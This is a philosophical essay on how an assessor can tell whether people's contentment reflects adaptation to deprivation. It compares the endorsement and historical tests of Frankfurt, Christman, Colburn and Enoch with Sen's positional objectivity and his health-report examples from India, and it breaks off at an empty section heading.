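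Under procedural independence, an assessor doesn't have to discount both the old contentment and the new discontent of the women of Mahabubnagar just because other people influenced both. If the programme taught the women about nutrition and let them argue back, it improved their ability to reflect, and their new discontent counts. If the organisers had shamed everyone who disagreed, the assessor would have to be more suspicious of the women's demands, although she might still conclude from their health that they needed clean water.

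To apply the condition, an assessor has to know which influences undermine reflection and which improve it. Christman replaces approval with the weaker requirement that people not feel alienated from their own traits. He lists influences that distort reflection, including drugs that prevent settled concentration, intimidation that keeps people from considering other ideas, and schooling that severely limits their chances to raise questions. In his view, distorting influences guarantee that a person's reflection will have a particular result.

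However, a guaranteed result cannot be the whole problem. A good arithmetic teacher all but guarantees that her pupils will conclude that seven and five make twelve. This is education because she has taught them to add, so they would give a different answer to a different sum. Education is much harder to distinguish from mere training when it concerns values. To decide whether a girl's teachers gave her good reasons to become a devoted wife or merely trained her to want it, an assessor needs some view about what the good reasons are. The assessor has then started to use a substantive test, which was Nussbaum's complaint about Brandt.

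Procedural independence is still useful, because an assessor can recognise drugs, threats and deliberate concealment without any opinion about marriage. It is harder to apply to ordinary upbringing, which influences children mostly through praise and example rather than threats. Culp, in *What Can we Learn from 'Postmodern' Critiques of Education*, discusses the worry that even education for autonomy may involve a kind of authoritarian indoctrination.

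An assessor might look for signs that a person can still reflect, whatever she has concluded. The assessor could ask her to describe a different way of life fairly, or to say what would change her mind, but should not mistake fluency for reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman holds that the reflection autonomy requires need not be conscious or highly deliberate, and that emotions can be part of it. An assessor who credited only people who could argue well would wrongly discount many others.

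### The Deferential Wife

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a good case for trying both tests. She tends not to form her own interests and values, and she doesn't defer to her husband on some matters in exchange for his deference on others. The philosopher Andrea Westlund, quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds her remarkable partly because she seems "so unambivalent about her subservient role". If an assessor asked which desires she wanted to act on, she would presumably name the desire to please her husband, and she would be sorry if it faded, so she passes Frankfurt's test.

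Frankfurt describes a similar person in another footnote to the 1971 essay, a man who admires someone so much that he wants to act on whatever desire moves that person, without knowing what it is. Frankfurt treats this as a technical complication, but it suggests asking the Deferential Wife whether she would still want to be deferential if her husband wanted a wife who argued with him. If she answers that she would then want to argue, her second-order volitions follow his wishes too. She still passes the test, but her approval is better evidence of what her husband wants than of whether the marriage is good for her. The philosopher Susan Babbitt argues that habitual servility defines this woman's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self.

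She meets the authenticity condition of Dworkin's test, so the result depends on how she came to approve of her role. She fails if her parents punished her whenever she disagreed with a man and she never met a woman who lived differently. She passes if she had a career, argued about marriage for years with friends who disapproved of it, and then settled on this life, even though she wants exactly the same things in both cases. Many real women would fall between these cases, having been praised throughout childhood for being obliging, and Dworkin's test gives no clear answer for them.

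Friedman accepts that a woman like this may be autonomous. Her account is content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't rule out any preference because of what the preference is for. If a woman stays with an abusive husband because of her religious or moral beliefs about marriage, and those beliefs express what she really cares about, Friedman holds that her decision can be autonomous, even if she knows it will limit her autonomy later. The woman may rank her future autonomy below other things. Friedman grants that people's reflections under coercion are a less reliable guide to what they care about, but she does not think them worthless.

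She also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The woman who stays passes a threshold, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. This seems to make the test depend partly on the content of people's choices, since one of two women who reflected equally well could count as more autonomous because of what she decided.

Friedman's view is most convincing about who has the authority to decide, since a woman who has reflected and decided to stay should have the last word. It is less helpful for assessing how she is faring, because someone can care deeply about a marriage that is doing her great harm. Westlund thinks wholehearted approval is not enough for autonomy and that a person must also be answerable to others for her commitments.

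### How much a pass or a failure tells an assessor

Endorsement tests are good at finding compulsions, habits that people have outgrown, and contentment that they are ashamed of. They are much worse at finding adaptation that has become part of a stable, well-integrated outlook, because people who have adapted this way have no conflict to report.

A failure is therefore usually more informative than a pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor tests only people who say they are content. Of those with good lives, 95% pass by endorsing their contentment, as do 85% of those with bad lives. A pass then multiplies the odds that a person's life is good by 95/85, or about 1.12, while a failure cuts those odds to a third (5/15). If the people with bad lives had adapted so completely that 95% of them also passed, neither result would change the odds.

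## Test how the desire was formed: Christman's historical condition

A historical test can catch some people whom endorsement tests miss, because it also looks at how a person came to want what she wants. Christman imagines a woman who remains devoted to her revolutionary activities only because somebody kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. She may identify with her devotion fully enough to meet Frankfurt's standard. But if she would disavow it on learning where it came from, Christman thinks her autonomy is in question.

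### The 1991 version

Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the observation that no person is self-made. His test therefore isn't whether a desire has outside causes but how the person would have reacted to them. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which are roughly these:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
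- Her lack of resistance did not come from factors that inhibit self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose a man has taken up his father's trade. He passes Christman's test if he noticed as a boy that his father's praise was drawing him towards the trade and didn't mind, but he fails if his father hid letters offering him other apprenticeships and he would have resisted had he known.

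Asking whether someone resisted while a desire was being formed can give odd results. A girl hates her violin lessons and hides the violin, but thirty years later she plays in an orchestra and is glad that her mother insisted. Her love of the violin seems to fail the test because she resisted the lessons. In later work, Christman looks at the person's attitude to the trait she ended up with. Someone can think his upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the character it gave him. The violinist's love of the violin passes this version of the test because she now accepts it.

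Christman also came to think his focus on desires was too narrow. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, he extends the test to values, character traits and other psychological states. The broader test is more useful to an assessor because a woman's acceptance of her place may depend more on what she values than on any particular desire.

### The five conditions of 2009

Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* contains a fuller version, which Quante quotes. It applies to a person's basic values and commitments. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to one of these if:

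1. She is able to form intentions based on it and act on them, which takes social, bodily and emotional skills as well as intellectual ones.
2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. Suppose that she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, given her lasting sense of who she is.
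5. Nothing would distort this imagined reflection.

The first two conditions are about competence. The other three are about authenticity, and they describe a single thought experiment.

Suppose Marta's parents took her out of school at twelve to keep house while her brothers stayed on. She is now forty, still keeps house for her brothers without pay, and says this is the life she wants. The test applies to her commitment to putting her brothers' needs before her own.

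Marta easily meets the first condition. She runs a household, deals with doctors and tradesmen, and does what she sets out to do. She might have failed it if severe depression had left her unable to act on any of her plans.

Marta also seems to meet the second, since she has changed her mind about her church and can explain why. The assessor is looking for a general ability, so it doesn't matter that she has never applied it to her position in the family.

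For the third condition, the assessor has to imagine Marta thinking about her commitment over weeks, when she is tired and when she is rested, at home and on a visit to a cousin who moved away, so that one bad afternoon doesn't decide the result. Marta also needs to know how she came to have the commitment, and there is more than one accurate way to tell her. One of her brothers might say that their parents taught her to care for people, while a neighbour might say that the parents trained an unpaid servant. Marta could react very differently to the two accounts, so an assessor who told her only one would be influencing the result.

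A person fails the fourth condition only if she is alienated from the trait, which takes both a feeling and a judgement. As Christman describes it, an alienated person feels bad about the trait and feels constrained by it, as if by an outside force. She wants to reject it and change it as far as she can. Marta passes if she concludes that her parents treated her unfairly but feels no wish to live differently, because she has made a judgement without the feeling. She also passes if she feels resentment whenever a brother leaves his plate on the table but always decides on reflection that her life is a good one, because she has the feeling without the judgement. To fail, she would have to be both repelled by her commitment and convinced that she could not go on living by it.

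This can produce strange results when feelings and judgement conflict. If Marta resents serving her brothers but thinks her resentment is wicked, she isn't alienated from her service. But she may well be alienated from her resentment, because she both dislikes it and judges that she should be rid of it.

The fifth condition is the hardest to apply to Marta. Christman counts restrictive schooling as a distorting factor, and Marta's schooling ended at twelve, but she later questioned her church. If the assessor decides that her upbringing would distort her reflection, she fails, even if that reflection would leave her content. Otherwise she probably passes.

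### How low the bar is

Christman moved from approval to non-alienation because he thought wholehearted approval was too much to ask. Most people have traits they accept with some regret, and he thinks this may even be healthy. Quante sympathises but argues that Christman has replaced a standard that is too strict with one that is too lenient.

Quante points out that people can approve of their own traits wholeheartedly or with reservations, consider them unimportant, or leave the question open. They can also reject a trait, either in an ordinary way or so deeply that it destroys their integrity and their capacity to act. Christman is unclear about whether ordinary rejection is enough to fail his test. If it is, the test may be about as demanding as the one he wanted to replace. If only deep rejection counts, which Quante takes to be the more charitable reading, hardly anyone fails. Marta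 could dislike her commitment, wish that her parents had never instilled it, and still pass because she copes with daily life.

Quante also denies that rejecting one of your own traits makes you less autonomous. A man who examines his snobbery and condemns it is exercising his capacity for self-criticism. If deep alienation undermines autonomy, Quante thinks this is because it leaves the person unable to function, regardless of how he judges his traits.

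Whether the bar is too low depends on what the assessor uses the test for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of someone who can speak for herself, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy protects people from paternalism, so any plausible account of it has to include most adults. A low bar is therefore appropriate for deciding whether Marta may make her own choices, but too low for judging how much her contentment reveals about her life. If she would even mildly reject her contentment on learning its history, the assessor has a reason to give it less weight as evidence.

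### Reflection that never happens

Christman does not require people to carry out this reflection, partly because it can do harm. In his example, a woman tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Her partner may be shocked even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. Examining one's own commitments can similarly weaken them. But Christman thinks being able to reflect isn't enough, because a person might spend her life acting on traits she would reject if she thought about them. He therefore asks what she would conclude if she did reflect.

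A review of the 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this requirement too weak. Under it, someone who lived in "the deepest dogmatic slumber" and never wondered what a good life was could still be fully autonomous, as long as reflection would not have alienated her. The reviewer also thinks the thought experiment conflicts with Christman's belief that people should speak for themselves in politics, because it lets others work out what they would think.

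For an assessor, the more serious problem is the risk of speaking for other people. An official might tell Marta that she would be horrified by her life if she really thought about it, and use this to dismiss what she says. This would wrongly discount her approval, and she could do little to contest it. To guard against this, the assessor can tell Marta what is known about her upbringing, give her time to reflect on it herself, and ask again.

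This isn't practical for a survey of thousands of people, so the assessor has to predict what they would say from people who have already reflected, such as the women of Mahabubnagar, who rejected their old contentment after learning about their health. But people who reconsider their lives may differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty women with Marta's upbringing spent a year in the city, and fourteen of them came to reject the role they were raised for. The women who chose to go were probably restless already, so Marta's chance of rejecting her role is probably lower than 70%. A better comparison would be women who had to move for some unrelated reason, such as a flood.

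### When upbringing shapes the standards

Marta has to judge her upbringing by some standard, and that standard may have come from her upbringing. Suppose her parents taught her that a good woman lives for her family. When the assessor tells her how they taught her this, she may well be grateful to them, and the more thoroughly they taught her, the more grateful she is likely to be.

In Pettigrew's example, a gay man grows up in a religious community that abhors his sexuality, and comes to prefer relationships with women because they are the only ones open to him. The community also limits what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone who prefers women, and the same happens at each higher level of preference.

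Enoch uses a case like this against Christman, in which a woman goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and she feels no conflict about it. The example comes from Khader, who makes a separate argument against procedural tests. Enoch thinks the woman's complete acceptance of her hunger makes her less autonomous, because it shows how deeply oppression has affected her. He argues that on Christman's account, she would count as fully autonomous once oppression had affected her deeply enough.

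Quante shows why Christman can't easily have the woman reflect by better standards than her own. If the imagined reflection uses her own standards, she may feel no alienation even when alienation would be appropriate. If it uses general assumptions about what people need, it will probably give the result Enoch wants, but it then has little to do with her or her life story and is close to being a substantive test.

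Christman's remaining option is to appeal to the fifth condition and say that the woman's upbringing distorted her reflection, so her lack of alienation doesn't count. But then, as Quante observes, the non-alienation condition doesn't decide the case. The assessor reaches a verdict by judging what kind of past the woman had, and learns nothing from her imagined reaction to it.

It is also hard to say how much the fifth condition should exclude. If it excluded every upbringing that shapes a person's standards, nobody would pass, including the daughter of two doctors, who grew up thinking medicine was the noblest profession. If it excluded only drugs, torture and the like, the hungry woman might pass, because her mother may have taught her through example and affection. Christman accepts that the condition needs refining, because everyone's reflection is systematically distorted to some extent.

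He also accepts that some of these people will pass his test. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece quotes his view that liberation from oppression needs a framework that "leaves the most room for disparate voices", including the voices of people who endorse authoritarian values. He may be right about who should have a say in politics, but the hungry woman's approval would still be poor evidence that she is doing well.

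### Colburn: explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn tries to identify what is wrong with some origins of desires without relying on the person's reaction to them. In this account, autonomy involves deciding for oneself what is valuable, which requires both independence and a disposition to endorse one's values on reflection. A person lacks independence if her commitment has a covert explanation, one that would no longer explain the commitment if she knew about it.

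His clearest example comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience come out wanting ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If the manager then tells them about the advertisements, some may decide that they would like an ice cream anyway. They now have reasons of their own, so the advertisements no longer fully explain what they want. Others may disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving. The advertisements could therefore fully explain a desire that a person sincerely accepts only while she didn't know about them.

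Colburn thinks the same is true of the fox, who can't sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes this only because he can't reach them. By contrast, a woman who learns that she wants dinner because her blood sugar is low still wants dinner, for the same reason as before.

In Marta's case, the test depends on details that Christman's test could overlook. She may say openly, "My parents brought me up to look after people, and I think they were right." This explanation doesn't have to stay hidden, so she passes. But perhaps she stays at home because she believes she is too stupid to do anything else, and believes this only because her parents found it convenient to tell her so. She could hardly go on believing it if she knew that. Her contentment then has a covert explanation, even if she would forgive her parents if she learned the truth.

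A lot of oppression is open, and Colburn's test can miss it. Jayamma may have known that she didn't get upset about her wage because getting upset would change nothing. If so, the explanation was not covert and her acceptance passes. Colburn could reply that the absence of covert influence is only a necessary condition of independence, so passing doesn't prove that a preference is autonomous. His test also catches harmless self-deception. A woman who failed to become an opera singer and has talked herself into thinking that singers lead miserable lives fails the test, as the fox does, although nobody needs to worry about her.

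Colburn allows one exception. Someone who has failed to change his own character might ask an expert to change it using covert techniques. The techniques work only if he doesn't notice them, but he decided openly to use them, so Colburn counts this as character planning.

### Enoch: the part injustice played

On Enoch's test, injustice towards a person can make the preferences it shapes less autonomous. Jayamma's case fits easily, because she was entitled to equal pay and the lack of it shaped what she accepted. Enoch doesn't need to show that she would be alienated from her acceptance or that anything was hidden from her.

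He rejects a simpler test, on which the hungry woman's preference is non-autonomous because going hungry is so bad for her. He thinks a woman could autonomously choose to go hungry for her husband if she did it out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it of her. People can also use unjust means to give someone better preferences. If officials brainwashed Marta into wanting an education, there would be nothing wrong with what she wanted, but the preference would not be fully hers. Pettigrew agrees that the content of a preference isn't enough to condemn it. He cites Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", a woman so unselfish that she took the leg of the chicken and sat in the draught. If a man in a fairly equal society came to live like this after a balanced upbringing, Pettigrew suspects we would find him strange but almost admirable.

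But Pettigrew also thinks that injustice sometimes improves people's preferences. He imagines a society that believes boys are naturally wise and never corrects them, while it gives girls plenty of freedom and criticises them when they are cruel or selfish. The men turn out badly and the women well. Because unjust treatment shaped the women's values, an assessor using Enoch's test would discount what the women want. She would give full weight to what the men want, unless she also counted their lack of moral education as an injustice to them.

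Enoch's test can also miss cases, such as the kiln worker who accepts her low pay because she read a bad book. In a footnote, Enoch considers someone who gets a false moral belief from a mistaken book. He is inclined to say that this person's autonomy is intact, but he isn't sure that this answer is satisfactory.

Enoch allows that people can later make such a preference their own. Marta might come to understand that her parents wronged her, think hard about her commitment to her brothers, and decide to keep it. But Enoch adds that the motives behind this decision must not be non-autonomous themselves. If her parents' injustice also shaped the standards by which she decided, she has not made the commitment her own. So although Enoch avoids Christman's problem when he asks where a preference came from, he faces it again when he asks whether someone has reclaimed it.

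The table shows how the three tests would probably treat the same four people.

| Person | Christman (2009) | Colburn | Enoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian, whose desires a cult leader has worked on since abducting him | Fails if the leader's methods distort his reflection | Fails if the methods work only while he is unaware of them | Fails |
| Jayamma, who accepts unequal pay | Passes, unless her upbringing distorts her reflection | Passes if she knows why she doesn't mind | Fails |
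| The failed opera singer who now thinks that singers are miserable | Passes if she can laugh about it | Fails | Passes |
| The kiln worker who believed a bad book | Passes if she would still agree with the book | Passes | Probably passes |

### What evidence each test needs

An assessor using Christman's test has to reconstruct a person's past, ideally from more than one witness, and find out how she reacts to it on several occasions. The assessor also needs evidence about whether those reactions are distorted, such as what happened to people in her community who asked awkward questions. A patient interviewer can do this for one woman, but it is very hard to do for a whole population.

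Colburn's test requires evidence about causes that the person herself cannot supply. In the cinema, the assessor could show the film to one audience with the advertisements and to another without them, and compare how many people wanted ice cream. If far more of the first audience wanted it, the assessor could tell them about the advertisements' effect and see whether they gave new reasons for wanting it or lost interest. Nobody can repeat Marta's childhood, although the assessor might learn something by comparing her with a sister whom their parents called clever.

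Enoch's test requires less information about the person's psychology and more about how other people treated them. Wage records would show that the kiln paid Jayamma less than the men. The assessor also needs a view of what justice requires, but Enoch thinks uncontroversial injustices will often be enough. It is harder to show that the injustice shaped the preference. He accepts that a preference may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it anyway, so the assessor must consider whether Marta would have chosen to look after her brothers in a family that had treated her fairly.

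Enoch warns that it will often be very hard to tell which description fits a particular woman, and that the methods needed to find out may be morally unacceptable. For instance, an official who wanted to know why a woman agreed to her marriage might have to question her about her childhood, faith and husband.

This is a good reason to adopt Quante's alternative, which he calls default and challenge. He gives up on a complete list of what autonomy requires and presumes that an adult is autonomous, reconsidering only if there is a specific and sufficient reason for doubt. An assessor could likewise give approval full weight until she has a reason to doubt it. She would have a reason to look further into Marta's approval because Marta's parents took her out of school at twelve and kept her brothers in, but not because she herself would hate Marta's life.

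## Compare what people report with their physical condition: Sen

For an assessor who gives approval full weight until she has a specific reason to doubt it, one good reason is a mismatch between what people say and their physical condition. The women of Mahabubnagar did not consider themselves malnourished, but they were. A nurse could have detected the malnutrition by weighing them, without knowing anything about their upbringing.

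Amartya Sen has long argued that judging welfare by happiness or satisfied desires neglects a person's physical condition. Sen (1987) points out in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that deprived people who see no prospect of change may sensibly take pleasure in small mercies and keep their desires modest. A measure of their happiness may then hardly reflect the fact that they are hungry.

Sen also complains that these measures neglect the person's own act of valuing one life over another. A woman who can't read may be cheerful most days and still think, if asked, that a life in which she could read would be better. A happiness survey records only her cheerfulness. A survey of desires might also miss her judgement if she has stopped wanting to learn because she sees no chance of it. Sen adds that people who accept traditional priorities may never have asked themselves such questions, and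 that political change sometimes consists in making them do so. An assessor who takes both complaints seriously therefore has to examine the woman's health without relying on her opinion of it, but also ask for more of her opinions than a happiness survey would.

Sen proposes to describe well-being by what a person is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading, or appearing in public without shame. He calls each real opportunity of this kind a capability, whether or not the person takes it up. Capabilities have no common unit, so somebody has to decide how much each one matters. Sen, unlike Nussbaum, declines to fix a list of them. The ability to be happy can count as one capability among others.

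### Position and person

A report can be both reasonable and misleading. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, uses the moon to explain how. Someone on Earth who says that the moon looks small from there isn't being subjective, because anyone else standing there could confirm it. The moon looked big to Neil Armstrong when he stepped onto it. These observations don't conflict, because each is about how the moon looks from a particular place. An observation is positionally objective if anyone in the same specified position would make it.

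A person's position can include traits such as eyesight as well as location. Dumitru (2018), in *Feminism, Agency and Objectivity*, recounts Sen's example of a short-sighted professor who doesn't know that a student in the last row is cheating. Anyone with the same eyesight in the same place would miss it too, so the variation between this professor and a sharp-eyed one is positional. If two professors with equally poor eyesight stood at the same desk and only one suspected the student, the variation would be personal.

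Sen treats this kind of personal peculiarity as one mark of subjectivity. The other is "mental manufacture", in which a person imagines a belief that should have come from observation. His example is an honest racist who is sure that members of some race have terrible defects of character but has never tried to observe them.

A person sometimes needs a positional view. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it with her palm. Sen argues that anyone who can't see the coin, including someone who has to bet on it, should still treat heads and tails as equally likely. Similarly, a farmer in Bihar who has never met a doctor may be making the best use of the evidence he has when he puts his tiredness down to hard work, even if he is anaemic.

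If anyone in the farmer's position would believe the same thing, his mistake is what Sen calls an objective illusion, a belief that is positionally objective but false. Sen returned to the subject in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). People who had only ever seen the moon from the ground, and had no other evidence, would be under such an illusion if they believed that the moon is small, but not if they believed only that it looks small from there. Asking ten thousand of them wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all be looking from the same place.

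An assessor who discounts the farmer's account of his health for this reason isn't accusing him of bad reasoning. The idea applies less clearly to contentment, which is partly a feeling. *"Positional Views" as the Cornerstone of Sen's Idea of Justice* interprets Sen as holding that sentiments depend on position as well as information. Perhaps anyone in Jayamma's position at the brick kiln would have felt as she did about the wage. But a feeling can't be false the way "I am healthy" can. Any illusion would be in the beliefs that support the feeling, such as a belief that women's work at the kiln is lighter than men's.

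### What to include in the position

Whether a belief is positionally objective depends on how the assessor describes the position. Sen imagines a terrified man who mistakes another person's rolled umbrella for a gun. If the position is "facing someone with an umbrella in good light", his observation is not positionally objective, since most people would see an umbrella. If the position also includes being terrified, others can understand why he saw a gun, and the observation is positionally objective.

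Prejudices can also be positionally objective. Sen considers a society that reserves certain skilled jobs for men, where many people believe that women are worse at those skills. Living there doesn't by itself make this belief positionally objective, because a person can live in such a society and disagree. But an assessor could also include a particular education, social conditioning and a tendency to conform in the description of the observer's position. With enough detail of this kind, anyone who met the description would hold the belief. Sen argues that any observation is positionally objective if the observer is described thoroughly enough.

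Adding conditions to the description can only make it easier for a belief to pass. If everyone who meets the original description holds the belief, so does everyone who meets the longer one, because they also meet the original. But a belief that fails under the original description may pass once the added conditions exclude everyone who disagrees.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of the 1,000 women in a district say that men and women there get equal treatment. The belief is not positionally objective for women in the district, since 200 of them disagree. Of the 600 who never went to school, 560 hold it, so it is not positionally objective for them either. If the assessor then looks only at unschooled women who dislike contradicting their neighbours, she may find that all 300 of them hold it. The belief now passes the test, but she has only found a description that predicts what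 these women will say, and has learned nothing new about how the district treats women.

The test's result therefore depends mostly on the choice of parameters, so an assessor should settle them before she looks at the answers. She should include whatever limits what people can observe, such as having no clinic or never having met women from elsewhere, but leave out the tendency to agree with the prevailing opinion, since that is part of what she is trying to explain. She should also talk to the 200 women who disagree. They live in the same district, so nobody can dismiss their criticism as a foreign idea, and Sen stresses that criticism of a society's beliefs can come from inside it.

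### Combine what people see from different positions

To find out how big the moon is, an astronomer has to go beyond how it looks from any one place. Sen calls this trans-positional assessment. It starts from positional observations, because every observation is made from some position, and it uses judgment in combining them. Averaging them would not work, because even if half the observers were on the moon, the average of what everyone saw would still not be its size.

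One of Sen's criteria is that a view deserves priority if it helps to connect the other observations. The view that the moon is large and far away explains both why it looks small from Earth and why it looked big to Armstrong, while the view that it is small explains only the first. But Sen warns that there may be no suitable combined view, or more than one, and that an assessor cannot simply pick a favourite position and treat what people see from there as the truth.

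That warning applies to doctors as well. Sen (2002), in *Health*, contrasts the "internal" view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, with the "external" view of doctors and pathologists. He notes that anthropologists in particular have criticised the external view as distant and insensitive, and he thinks a good practitioner would want both views. A doctor can measure a woman's haemoglobin, but she knows better what it is like to carry water while anaemic.

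In ethics, Sen finds a similar method in Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined outsider who considers how things look from each person's position before judging. He contrasts the spectator with social contract theories, in which the members of a group look for terms they could all accept. The spectator can judge even when a choice affects who will exist, as in population policy, whereas a negotiation needs a fixed set of members. But agreement among everyone involved gives an arrangement a moral force that an outsider's approval can't.

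Dumitru describes how Sen later used the spectator to criticize the philosopher John Rawls, whose social contract includes only the members of one society. Sen calls this closed impartiality and worries that a group deliberating alone may be swayed by prejudices all its members share. Smith's method is open, since the spectator can look at a society's values from a distance. An assessor who asked every household in a village about its treatment of women and weighed the answers equally would be impartial in the closed sense. Open impartiality would also require her to find out what people from other places think of that treatment.

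Like trans-positional assessment, the spectator takes every position into account without being bound to any of them. But the spectator judges only what is fair, while trans-positional assessment also covers facts, such as whether somebody is ill. A combined view about illness is easier to check than one about fairness, because a wrong view about illness will eventually conflict with the death records.

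### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen's best-known example compares Indian states. In the 1992 lecture, he gives life expectancy at birth in Kerala as more than 70 years, against an Indian average of 57. Kerala also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. In Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, surveys found very little perceived illness, but death rates were extremely high.

Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen of the Harvard School of Public Health extended the comparison to the United States. Sen writes that for most illnesses people in Kerala reported higher rates than people in the rest of India, and that Americans reported higher rates still. Anyone who relied on these reports would have to conclude that Americans were the least healthy of the three groups, followed by people in Kerala, and that the healthiest people lived in the Indian states with the worst schools and clinics.

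Sen explains the pattern by Kerala's high literacy and extensive public health services. Regular medical care does two things at once. It makes people healthier, and it makes them more aware of the illnesses they still have. A simple formula shows how the second effect can outweigh the first:

reported illness = share of people who are ill × share of the ill who recognise it

| Invented region | People who are ill | Share of the ill who recognise it | People who report illness |
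|---|---|---|---|
| Few clinics | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Many clinics | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Excellent care | 15% | 100% | 15% |

The second region has half as much illness as the first, but ill people there are four times as likely to recognise that they are ill, so twice as many people report illness. Better care raises reported illness as long as recognition grows by a larger factor than illness shrinks. Once nearly everybody recognises their illnesses, further improvements in health reduce the number of reports, as in the third region.

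The state pattern holds across surveys. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2022) compared national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014 and found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh.

Even so, life expectancy is an imperfect check on reports of illness, because many illnesses don't kill people. Arthritis and bad backs are common in old age, so a state where more people reach old age may have more of them. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Kerala in which the odds of illness were more than four times as high for people over sixty as for younger adults. Some of Kerala's extra illness could be real. To separate the two explanations, an assessor would have to compare people of the same age and examine them medically. The reports from Bihar remain doubtful, since it is hard to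 believe that a population with such high death rates was unusually free of illness.

States can also differ in this way when individuals don't. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness, as Sen's explanation would suggest, but Srinivasan and colleagues found more reported illness among people of lower status.

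### Women in rural India and widows in Bengal

Sen applies the same reasoning to differences between men and women. Indian women had higher death rates than Indian men at every age from a few months after birth until about 35 or 40, but they typically reported no more illness than men and sometimes much less. They also used hospitals less, even in big cities. Less contact with doctors makes women more vulnerable to disease and less likely to say they have one. Sen thinks many women had also accepted more discomfort and illness as a normal part of life.

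These deaths show up in population figures, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own health. In the 1987 paper, Sen gives about 106 women per 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 93 in India. Within India, the figure ranged from 87 or 88 in Haryana and Punjab to 103 in Kerala. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched the African average.

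Yet when researchers asked rural women about inequality between the sexes, the women showed no strong sense of it. Sen reports that some people took this as proof that there was no real inequality, and objected that raising the question would bring an alien idea into the harmony of village life. He replies that the appearance of harmony helps to sustain the inequality.

Sen's 1987 analysis of households suggests how adaptation can cause deprivation as well as result from it. A husband and wife could divide the food and chores in many ways that would leave both better off than separating. Sen argues that if one of them values her own well-being less, she will tend to end up with a division that is worse for her. A woman who thinks she needs little may get less to eat, and then come to think she needs even less. In a village where this is common, the women who complain least could be among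 the worst fed. Sen doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

Some of these women may have been describing their families rather than themselves. Sen discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare made no sense in such a society. Sen disagrees, because people's sense of their own interests varies within these societies and can change, for example when women take paid work. Undernourishment also harms a woman whether or not she can answer questions about her welfare.

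Sen also discusses the Bengali widows whom Begon defends as possibly rational. He cites a survey from 1944, the year after the worst of the famine, in which hardly any widows said they were in "indifferent health", whereas widowers, in Sen's words, "complained massively about just that". This contrast is weaker evidence than the death rates. Sen's lecture reports no medical examinations of the same people, so the widowers may really have been in worse health. "Indifferent health" is also a vague phrase, so people's expectations could easily have affected their answers. The widows' lack of complaint is suspicious mainly because other evidence shows that Indian women were generally worse off than men.

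### The test in steps, and its limits

An assessor could apply Sen's ideas in five steps.

1. Choose a condition that matters to the person's report and measure it without asking for her opinion. Body weight, blood tests and death records are all suitable.
2. Describe the person's position before looking at what people in it say, including what they have had a chance to see and learn.
3. Ask whether others in the same position say the same. If they do, the position probably explains the report. If they don't, listen to the ones who disagree.
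4. Collect views from other positions, including those of doctors and of people who have moved away, and look for an account that explains all of them.
5. Discount the parts of the report that this account gives reason to distrust, and leave the rest alone.

Given their weight, their lack of information and their later change of mind, the women in Mahabubnagar were most likely malnourished and had no way of recognising it. The assessor should therefore reject their earlier belief that they were well nourished and treat their contentment as poor evidence about their health.

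The test is much less useful when there is no physical deprivation to measure. Marta, who keeps house for her brothers without pay, may be in excellent health, and a medical examination would not show whether she has a good life. Jayamma's wage is easy to measure, but measuring it doesn't establish what she is entitled to. An assessor who relied on physical measurements alone would miss any adaptation that didn't harm people's health.

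Measurements of a group can also mislead an assessor about one of its members. High death rates among young women in a district are a reason to offer all of them a check-up, but they don't show that a particular woman is wrong when she says she feels well.

A poor physical condition doesn't always show that someone lacks a capability, either. A woman who fasts for religious reasons may weigh as little as one who can't afford food, but only the first could eat if she chose to, so the assessor has to find out what options each woman has. Dumitru notes Sen's concession that practical limits may force an assessor to look only at what people have achieved, not what they could have achieved. In that case, the assessor should at least ask a thin woman whether she is fasting. Sen also recognises that people have goals besides their own well-being, so a thin woman may, like some of the Bengali widows,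 be putting her children first.

For pain and similar sensations, Sen gives priority to the person's own view. A headache or a bout of nausea is part of being ill and not just a sign of it, and a doctor can hardly diagnose pain in someone who feels none. A woman who says her back hurts is still in pain even if her X-ray looks normal.

This priority covers what she feels, but not whether she counts it as illness. A woman who has had backache for twenty years may say in a survey that she is well because she thinks all women's backs ache. She isn't wrong about the sensation, since the survey had no question about it. An assessor would learn more by asking whether her back hurts when she carries water.

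## Measure how far a person's position shapes the report

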